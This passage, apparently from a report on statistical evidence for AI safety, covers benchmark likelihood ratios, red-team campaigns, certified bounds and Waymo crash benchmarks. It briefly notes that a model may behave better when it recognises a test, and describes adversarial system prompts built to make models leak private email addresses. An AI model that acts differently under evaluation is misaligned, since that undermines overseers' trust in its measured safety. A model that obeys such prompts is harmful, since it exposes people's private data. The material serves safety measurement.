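A clean result can still be informative about the kind of prompt in the suite. Kaur calculates how far it should shift a reader's belief between two possible harm rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. A model with the higher rate gets through n independent prompts without a harmful reply with probability 0.99^n, and a model with the lower rate does so with probability 0.995^n. Their ratio is called the likelihood ratio:

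(0.99 / 0.995)^n

The reader's new odds on the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. The ratio falls to one half at 138 prompts, a tenth at 458 and a hundredth at 915.

Halving the odds would lead a reader who thought the two rates equally likely to favour the lower one by only two to one. By the clean-run formula from the first section, the lowest 95% upper bound that 138 clean prompts can support is about 2.1%. Kaur's calculation compares two chosen rates, while a guarantee has to exclude every rate above its limit.

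Rarer harms need proportionally larger tests. It takes 13,862 clean prompts to halve the odds that the harm rate is 0.01% rather than 0.005%. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the largest practical test. At that size, a clean result can't halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 against a rate half as high. For harms that may be rarer than this, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

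The limit depends on the chosen maximum. A developer who could generate and grade ten million independent prompts would lower the limit to about 1.4 in ten million. Independence is harder to achieve than volume, because authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. In one of Kaur's examples, each template has 25 variants and the correlation between their results is 0.1. A suite of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, would then be equivalent to only about 150 independent prompts.

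Kaur also finds that, for a suite of 520 prompts and a possible harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as a single harmful reply. This is easy to misread because both results favour the lower rate, the clean result by a factor of about 14 and the single harmful reply by about 7. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful replies in 520 prompts, so even one is fewer than expected. At a possible rate of 0.1%, the two results favour different rates, and both are weak evidence. A clean result cuts the odds on the higher rate by 23%, while one harmful reply raises them by 54%.

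These sample sizes also weaken the argument that fixed suites make models comparable. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, Kaur estimates that a comparison on AdvBench would detect the difference only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model. This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent samples. Since both models answer the same prompts, a paired comparison could need fewer prompts if the models tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, the difference between two fairly safe models on a suite of a few hundred prompts is often noise.

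### Discrimination and attack success

Red-teamers can learn much more from each trial than from a prompt on a fixed list. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to whole attack campaigns, in which an expert keeps adapting to the model's replies. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign draws a harmful reply from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A campaign that fails multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

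If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this when the choice is between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If q₁ is still 90% but q₀ is 85%, perhaps because the grader counts harmless mentions of a chemical as harmful, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third, and if q₁ and q₀ are equal, it doesn't change the odds.

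All three procedures succeed equally often against an unsafe model, so attack success alone doesn't distinguish them. Discrimination, the gap between q₁ and q₀, determines how strongly a clean result supports safety. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them for any real red team.

To estimate q₁, testers need a reference model that is known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the target behaves better because it recognises the test, q₁ will be lower for the target than for the reference model, and a clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula implies. Testers must also count each campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains, because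 each message depends on the previous replies.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that sells security testing, and the conclusion that skilled attacks are more useful than large prompt collections suits that business. But the formulas are simple enough for readers to check themselves.

The hypotheses in the campaign calculation concern what attackers can make the model do, so the calculation does not need P(x). That makes it useful for deciding whether to release a model with a dangerous ability. It does not give the probability that a given use ends in failure, which would also depend on how many users attack the model and how skilled they are.

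### Certificates over constructed distributions

Some researchers use the suite itself as the reference distribution. They write a rule that generates prompts, sample prompts from it at random, and issue a certificate for the distribution the rule defines, so the sampling assumptions hold by design.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) did this for requests that try to extract private email addresses. The researchers started with 50 requests built from the public Enron email archive. For each request, a program generated 200 adversarial system prompts from a text that told the model it was restoring a damaged database. After each sentence of that text, the program inserted each of 20 extra instructions, such as an order not to add caveats, with a probability of 5%. The researchers then drew 300 of the resulting 10,000 request-prompt combinations at random.

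For each prompt drawn, BEAVER explores the model's possible replies, starting with the most probable, and adds up the probability of those that contain a listed address. This total is a lower bound on the chance of a leak, and adding all the unexplored probability gives an upper bound. For replies of up to 16 tokens (short pieces of text), the true chance is certain to lie within these bounds, whereas repeated sampling can only estimate it. The researchers call a prompt risky if the model leaks a listed address more than 10% of the time.

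For each of five openly available models, between 145 and 162 of the 300 prompts were risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the 10,000 combinations are therefore risky for each model. The study's introduction applies this figure to all its tasks, but its table supports it only for email addresses. The minimum was 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text.

The 42% depends on the rule. A different persona or a higher chance of inserting instructions could change it, and there is no evidence that attackers compose their prompts this way. Drawing more prompts would narrow the interval, but they would still be built from the same 50 requests. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that anyone who adopts a model recompute the certificate for the prompts they will serve. That requires knowing the distribution of those prompts, so the original problem of defining a distribution remains.

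The certificate also works better as a warning than as an assurance. When the bounds are too wide to classify a prompt, BEAVER leaves it open rather than counting it as risky. In the insecure-code test of Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, 103 prompts were risky, 54 were safe and 143 remained open. A safety guarantee would have to count the open prompts as possible failures too, which brings the total to 246 of the 300 prompts.

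Other certificates cover the judge models that decide whether a reply is safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tune an existing judge on labelled pairs of prompts and replies, and compress the change into a very short file. They bound the judge's error rate on new pairs by combining its error rate on the labelled pairs with a penalty that grows with the length of the file and shrinks with the number of pairs. The penalty can be small because a short file can store little about individual examples. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest file is only 80 bits before any further encoding.

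On BeaverTails, a benchmark of about 300,000 pairs, the method certified maximum error rates of 17% to 23% for five judges. Standard fine-tuning produced files so long that the bound was 100%. The certificates hold only while the model that writes the replies, its settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same. Each benchmark stood in for that distribution. A developer who wanted a guarantee for its own service would need labelled pairs from that service, and new pairs whenever the model or its use changed.

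Even for the right distribution, error rates of this size would be far too high for the guarantees in the first section. If an assistant fails once in 1,000 uses, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of its harmless replies would raise about ten false alarms for every real failure.

### The population behind a suite

Survey statisticians draw a sample from a list or rule called the sampling frame. A test suite with a documented frame represents a definite population, even if that population resembles no group of users. One version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, has such a frame. According to Kaur, the test's developers started with the Chinese questions, removed those with highly sensitive keywords, and cut the rest to 300 in each of seven categories, or 2,100 in total. They did this because commercial services filter some questions and limit how many a tester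 can send.

This version therefore represents Chinese multiple-choice questions without highly sensitive keywords, split equally among seven categories. A score on it measures how well a model recognises the safe answer in a list, which is a different skill from responding safely to an open request. A company that knew how often its own users' questions fell into each category could reweight the categories to match. Reweighting could not restore the sensitive questions, because this version contains none.

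## Guarantees limited to stated users and conditions of use

A developer can choose a population before building a test suite, rather than asking afterwards which population the suite represents. On this view, a general-purpose model should have many narrow guarantees, each for one group of users with one kind of task, and no general guarantee. Zhao makes the fullest case for this view, arguing that reliability depends on the users as well as the model, so "how good is this model in general?" is the wrong question.

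In the first section, two users with different task mixes met different failure rates. Users also differ in what they count as a failure. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families. Models adapted to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which human participants overlooked. Someone who can check the answers may prefer such a model, while someone who can't may prefer one that declines more often, so a single failure rate can't reflect both preferences.

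### A claim for one billing service

Zhao's example is an assistant that helps a company's customers with their bills. It can read the company's policy documents and a restricted summary of the customer's account, and it can recommend that a person take over, but it can't change the account. Under the proposed claim, the company accepts the assistant for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%.

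A conversation starts with a new dispute. It ends when the assistant answers or hands the case over, the customer gives up, or the exchange reaches a set limit. The company has to decide in advance how to count each ending, since a handover could be a success or a failure. "Serious" means level 3 or higher on a severity scale. Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is settled might qualify, but an awkward phrase would not.

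By the clean-run formula, 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough. Zhao considers a case with some failures, in which the estimated failure probability is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The company should withhold acceptance because the bound exceeds the 2.5% limit, although the true probability may well be below it. Twelve serious failures in 670 independent conversations would produce roughly these figures. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the bound under the limit.

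All the numbers in Zhao's example are hypothetical, including the 2.5% threshold, which would allow up to one serious failure in every 40 conversations. Zhao draws on published studies for individual parts of the wider research programme but says that nobody has validated the whole.

The claim applies to a fixed version of the service and has a review date. A change to any part of that version, or a new group of customers, may require an earlier reassessment. A new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same, so the company has to record the judge's version separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes similar limits for agents and sorts changes by whether they void a profile, require some retesting or have no effect. Under that proposal, an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average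 performance.

### What customers ask and how they word it

Zhao describes use at two levels. The first is how often each kind of demand occurs, such as a complaint about a double charge. The second is how the users word and format that demand. For a group of users u, let P_u(d) be the share of demands of kind d, and let K_u(x | d) be the share of those demands that arrive in the form x. If f(x) is the chance of failure on that form, the group's failure probability is

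p_u = Σ_d P_u(d) · Σ_x K_u(x | d) · f(x)

Suppose that 30% of billing disputes concern double charges. Half of the customers with these disputes write a clear sentence, on which the assistant fails 1% of the time. The other half paste in a fragment of the bill, on which it fails 9% of the time. A tester who tries only clear sentences will record a failure rate of 1% for double charges, while customers experience 5%. Double charges then add 1.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, instead of the 0.3 expected from the test, and use up more than half of the 2.5% limit.

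Zhao's main evidence for the second level is the 76-point swing in accuracy that Sclar and colleagues found between prompt formats. That result dates from 2024 and concerns a model from 2023, so the effect may be much smaller in current models. Zhao also points out that the result doesn't show how often formatting causes failures in service, which depends on the formats people use.

A tester who draws real conversations at random captures both levels and should not correct for wording again. Testers who write their own prompts for each category of use need to address the second level separately. Automatic paraphrases are a poor substitute for real wording, because a paraphrase may change the request or be something no customer would write. Zhao suggests studying users' past edits and asking people to phrase the same request themselves. If the shares remain uncertain, testers can take the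 worst result over a plausible range. In the invented example, if between 30% and 70% of customers with a double charge paste in a fragment, the failure rate for these disputes is between 3.4% and 6.6%, and a cautious tester would use 6.6%.

### Intended purpose and expected use in EU law

The EU's AI Act also ties some duties to a stated use. *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is close to Zhao's position.

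A statement of purpose does not fully define a reference distribution, because it specifies which uses belong to the population but not how common each one is. Two firms could buy the same recruitment system for the same stated purpose and receive very different job applications.

The limits of a general-purpose system's intended purpose are uncertain. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose would include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted the excluded use. Screening job applications with a general assistant could therefore count as misuse if the provider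 had clearly ruled it out everywhere, and as part of the intended purpose otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may set a high bar. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the duties for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment apply only from 2 December 2027.

The act treats general-purpose models differently from systems. It defines such a model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, however the provider places it on the market. According to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, providers must document the tasks a model can perform, the kinds of system that can incorporate it and the policies on acceptable use. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or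 major cyberattacks.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for these providers to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, they should describe past and expected use of the model and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. When they review their safety framework, they must consider expected use over the next 12 months. They must test the model with tools and supporting software like those in planned products. The tests must also cover any other setting in which the provider knows that other companies already use similar models, unless it can rule out the same use of its own model.

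Testers must also match the skill of the malicious users relevant to each risk, so a provider can't restrict the assessment to well-behaved customers. But under the Code, providers describe how a model is used without having to state how often each use occurs, and they may estimate risk qualitatively. A provider can therefore comply without defining a reference distribution.

The Code does have a counterpart to Zhao's conditions for reassessment. Providers must state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold, and update their report if the model's tools, use or integration into other systems changes materially. For their most capable models, they must normally send an update at least every six months.

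### Uses outside every stated domain

A guarantee limited to stated uses leaves open who is responsible for other uses. Under the draft guidelines, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer's firm uses it to screen CVs anyway. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb", because companies could become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

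The rule assigns a duty but produces no evidence about how the system performs. A firm that gradually started using the assistant to screen CVs has probably never tested it for that purpose, and Microsoft's tests of other uses would provide little evidence of how well it screens them. The rule also applies only when the new use is high-risk. The duties on deployers do not cover many private uses, because the act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activities. If someone at home gets bad advice about a rash from an assistant sold for writing emails, neither the deployer's duties nor the Code's rules on systemic risk are likely to help, although other laws may apply.

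A provider can reduce the problem by making actual use match the stated domain more closely. Suppose one in ten requests to the billing assistant is unrelated to billing. A filter stops 95% of these requests and wrongly turns away 2% of genuine disputes. About 0.6% of the conversations that get through are then off-topic. Even if all of them ended in a serious failure, the company could establish an overall failure rate below 2.5% by showing that the rate for genuine disputes is below about 1.9%. The company would have to measure the filter's accuracy on real off-topic requests, and again if users learned to disguise them.

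This works for a billing service because the company can describe which requests belong there. The provider of a general assistant would have to refuse every request outside a list of tested uses, which would defeat much of the assistant's purpose. It can more plausibly exclude a short list of dangerous uses. The Code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users, widening access gradually, filtering requests and training the model to refuse. The Code requires these measures to be robust enough against deliberate attempts to get around them, but gives no figures on how well they work. If a provider publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without its filters or access limits.

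Limiting who can use an agent does not limit what the agent encounters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that the classical definition of reliability does not transfer directly to agents, partly because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. A company could restrict a purchasing agent to ten trained employees and still have no control over the text on a supplier's website, so it would also have to restrict the sites and tools the agent can reach.

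### Whether narrow claims add up

Suppose that a developer has guarantees for many groups of users. Let w_u be the share of all use that comes from group u, and let w_0 be the share outside every group, with failure probability p_0. The failure probability for the model as a whole is

p = Σ w_u · p_u + w_0 · p_0

If every group's failure probability is below 2.5%, the failure probability for any mixture of those groups is also below 2.5%. The developer can therefore make a claim about all covered use without knowing each group's share, and so without the general distribution that the narrow guarantees were meant to avoid. This holds as long as use within each group stays as tested and all the guarantees count comparable failures. A serious billing error and a serious programming error may not be comparable.

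The uncovered share of use can still account for most of the overall bound. If 10% of use falls outside every group and nobody has tested it, the bound rises to 12.25% (0.9 × 2.5% + 10%). The developer also needs to estimate that share, which requires at least some data on total use.

Confidence levels are harder to combine. Among 1,000 guarantees at 95% confidence, as many as 50 could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 hold, the simplest correction requires 99.995% confidence in each. The number of consecutive failure-free conversations needed for each service then rises from 119 to 392, or 392,000 across all the services. Since each guarantee applies to a fixed version, replacing the underlying model would mean establishing all of them again.

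Some of this work can be shared. Zhao suggests statistical models that supplement the evidence on small groups with evidence from similar ones, with light monitoring between full rounds of testing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that a platform have one profile for the controls it enforces, which the profiles of the agents it hosts can then cite. For example, a platform that blocks every payment above a fixed limit could demonstrate this once for all its agents.

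Adding more such guarantees would not cover an attacker who studies the service and chooses requests to defeat it. Zhao accepts this and calls for a separate security argument based on adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning, because an attacker's requests need not follow the distribution of ordinary use.

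## How automated driving defines its domain and counts exposure

Driverless taxis operate in a bounded domain, which a general-purpose assistant lacks. Their makers declare where and when the vehicles may drive, count the miles they cover there, and compare their crashes with those of human drivers. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that researchers published nearly 20 such comparisons in the past decade. Everyone who wrote the paper works for Waymo, the American robotaxi company that has released the most data.

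### Permitted conditions and their frequencies

Engineers call the stated domain an operational design domain. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces a version that defines it as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed a driving system. These can include limits on place, weather, time of day, or the kinds of road and traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another standard, ISO 34503, provides a taxonomy and a format for describing such domains. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, it applies mainly to vehicles with limited domains, since a "level 5" vehicle (none exists yet) could by definition drive everywhere.

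*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reports that Waymo's domain in June 2024 covered nearly all the roads in its service areas except freeways and roads with speed limits above 50 mph. The cars did not operate when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeded certain thresholds.

A domain of this kind, like a statement of intended purpose, lists conditions but not how often they occur. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the domain, a high-level description in words, from the real-world distribution of conditions. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers. The list of permitted conditions could not have predicted Waymo's share, because that share depends on when customers want rides.

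### Why researchers count miles

A crash rate needs a measure of exposure, the amount of driving over which the crashes occurred. Scanlon and colleagues borrow three tests for this measure from insurance. It should be proportional to the expected loss, easy to obtain and verify, and preferably the one people have used before. Miles do fairly well on all three, and all of the nearly 20 comparisons used them.

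If miles are counted for each vehicle, failures have to be too. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so Waymo argues that its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Using the 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

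*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations for studies of automated vehicle crashes, drawn up by a working group from universities, insurers and industry, including Waymo and its then competitor Cruise. It advises researchers to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because equal increases in miles per crash can correspond to different reductions in crashes. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash reduces crashes by 50%, while an increase from 750,000 to 1 million reduces them by 25%.

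Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, which rules out calculating crash rates for most companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. It can therefore include every operator, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

### RAND's calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. US crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. The calculation treats each mile as one draw and applies the clean-run formula from the first section, with confidence level C and failure probability F per mile:

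n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover this distance, and would have to do so without a death. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to match that rate.

By an exact calculation, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. If the cars were truly 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference with 95% confidence, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it at that confidence level.

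*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like the 5 billion miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small for that estimate, since the fleet would have had about 43 fatalities, but it is serious for much safer fleets. For cars with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same RAND formula gives about 78 million miles. This must be too low, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

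The clean-run distance also depends on whose deaths the benchmark counts. RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Without them, the human rate would be lower and the clean-run distance longer. The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994 and 1.20 in 2024, and at the 2024 rate the clean-run distance would be about 250 million miles.

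### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to RAND's 275 million. But the company does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It instead reports rates for broader categories of crashes, regardless of who was at fault. Its cars were in 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for the human benchmark. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.67 and 3.77.

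The first comparison is based on about three crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles, still a seventh of the human rate. Waymo needs a police report to confirm a serious injury and marks a case as unknown if it can't get one in time, so the count could be somewhat low. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and any serious doubt has to be about whether the human rate comes from comparable driving.

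The rates also combine all the software versions that have driven without a human driver since the service began. Waymo says splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. The record is therefore not a guarantee for the current version.

### Building a comparable human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then corrects the any-injury figure for crashes that people never reported to the police, an estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally. This means dividing the reported number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the any-injury benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and Waymo's advantage would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious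 injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its advantage on those outcomes look smaller than it is.

The last step matches the human miles to Waymo's by location. Chen and colleagues divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. If P_W(s) is the share of Waymo's miles in cell s, and h(s) is the human crash rate there, then

matched benchmark = Σ P_W(s) · h(s)

This is the reweighting used earlier for skewed test suites, applied to human crash records instead of test results. It gives the crash rate that human drivers would have if they spread their miles across the county as Waymo does. In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was 1.14 in Phoenix and 1.21 in Los Angeles.

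The same method works for time of day. Chen and colleagues compared the hours of Waymo's driving in San Francisco with human traffic from 2016. The last column gives the human rate of airbag crashes relative to the daily average:

| Time | Waymo's miles | Human miles | Relative crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.87 |
| 6–9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.52 |
| 9 a.m.–3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.87 |
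| 3:30–6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.85 |
| 6:30 p.m.–3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.52 |

Multiplying each relative rate by Waymo's share of miles and adding the results gives 1.15 (1.16 in the study, which used unrounded figures). People who drove at the same hours as Waymo would have about 15% more airbag crashes per mile than the average driver.

These adjustments can raise or lower the benchmark. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, so the location factor was below 1. A city-wide benchmark would have made Waymo look safer than it should have at that stage. As the service spread to the busier north-east of the city, the factor rose above 1, and the same benchmark would have made Waymo look less safe than it should have.

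Waymo's own researchers designed the method, which now mostly favours Waymo, so it matters that outsiders can check it. Waymo publishes its miles and the human data for each cell. Variation within a cell is harder to check. A robotaxi may use different streets from the other cars in the same square kilometre, and the public traffic data lack detail on local streets.

### How much the choice of benchmark matters

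Waymo's own injury-crash rate differs little between cities, but the human benchmark differs a great deal:

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo, any injury | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

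The San Francisco cars' advantage would fall from 90% to 66% if an analyst compared them with the Phoenix benchmark. The overall benchmark of 3.77 is the average of these five benchmarks, weighted by Waymo's miles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes in the overall benchmark. Moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix would therefore lower Waymo's overall percentage advantage even if Waymo's cars and human drivers all drove the same way as before.

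A newer study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, matches location, hour and day of the week together. It found that people who drove when and where Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general driving population. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than this matched population. Compared with the general driving population, the reduction would be roughly 69% to 75%. The adjustment is large, but Waymo's cars crash less often with or without it.

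Location can affect the rate of fatal crashes more than any plausible difference between drivers. On surface streets, human drivers' rate of involvement in fatal crashes is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*. A fleet that matched the national average would have about a third of the human rate in Memphis but about three times the human rate in Boston. By RAND's formula, the distance a fleet must drive without a fatal crash to show that it matches local drivers would be 8.4 times as long in Boston as in Memphis.

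Researchers must also decide which drivers to include in the benchmark. Waymo's covers everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers, because the company wants to measure its effect on current safety. Someone who thinks a robotaxi should match a sober, attentive driver would want a stricter benchmark, but Waymo notes that nobody has mileage figures for such drivers. Data do exist for drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles. The study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

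### An independent estimate

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It reports 68% fewer crash involvements per mile over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82% and 95%, but it covers all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, including those that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's 82%.

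The property-damage cases required judgement because companies have had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. IIHS's researchers read the reports and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 public-road crashes in which automation was driving, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. However, people often fail to report crashes that meet the legal threshold. Human crash records are therefore probably less complete than this standard assumes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are.

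The disagreement is largest in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the difference again comes from counting minor crashes. Location may also contribute, since IIHS describes a comparison within the same cities but mentions no adjustment for neighbourhoods. If it made none, applying the factor of 1.38 from Chen and colleagues would raise the reduction from 35% to about 53%.

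IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Cruise, Zoox and other companies had another 70 police-reportable crashes in its data, but IIHS could not calculate their crash rates because they do not disclose their driverless miles. Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies' driverless cars, since earlier evidence from San Francisco suggests that the companies differ. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise's considerably more often.

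### Deaths, freeways and new cities

Some researchers who accept Waymo's results warn against applying them too broadly. IIHS's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. The RAVE checklist urges caution in predicting severe crashes from minor ones, because the two often have different causes.

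Waymo's data support that caution. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark predicts, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. They had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where the benchmark predicts 13, which is not a statistically significant difference. The overall 82% reduction is an average over one mix of crashes, and fatal crashes may have a different mix. Waymo responds with a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the role of the other driver. Because people caused all of these crashes, the simulation can't reveal new kinds of fatal error that only a computer would make.

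The published comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Human drivers are involved in fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways. Waymo would therefore have to drive 2.3 times as far without a fatal crash on freeways to meet the human standard there. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) provides separate freeway benchmarks for future comparisons.

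The evidence on new cities is more encouraging. Waymo's injury-crash rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, including Austin and Atlanta, which it entered later. However, the Atlanta figure is based on only about seven crashes. A similar rate in another warm city would be unsurprising, but none of the five areas has much snow, so these figures are weak evidence about how Waymo would perform in Boston in January.

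Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release based on a safety case, not these statistics. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by tests and simulations, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo then uses crash rates on the road to check that argument.

### What carries over to AI assistants

An AI developer could copy the practice of stating a domain, provided it also published how often each kind of use occurs there. Matching exposure, which means comparing error rates over the same mix of cases, would be just as useful. Suppose a company's staff make mistakes in 1% of simple billing disputes and 6% of complex ones, and handle equal numbers of each, for an overall error rate of 3.5%. The company's AI assistant handles nine simple disputes for every complex one and has an overall error rate of 2%. With the assistant's mix of disputes, staff would have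 an error rate of only 1.5%, so the assistant does worse than staff on that mix even though its overall rate is lower than theirs.

Waymo separates outcomes by severity, so it can make firm claims about injuries before it has enough miles to make any about deaths. An AI developer could also publish one bound for wrong answers and another for serious harm. With a single bound, thousands of harmless conversations could make it hard to see the lack of evidence about dangerous ones.

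General-purpose models have no obvious counterpart to the mile. A one-line translation and a programming task that takes an agent all afternoon may each count as one conversation, although the second gives the system far more chances to do damage. The number of conversations therefore fails the insurers' first test, that exposure should be proportional to expected loss.

A human baseline is also missing for most uses. Police forces and road agencies have recorded crashes and traffic for decades, but nobody keeps comparable records of how often friends give each other bad medical advice. A baseline is feasible mainly where a company already checks the work of its staff, as in the billing example. Failures are also harder to count than crashes, which leave damage that someone has to repair, because a person who gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong.

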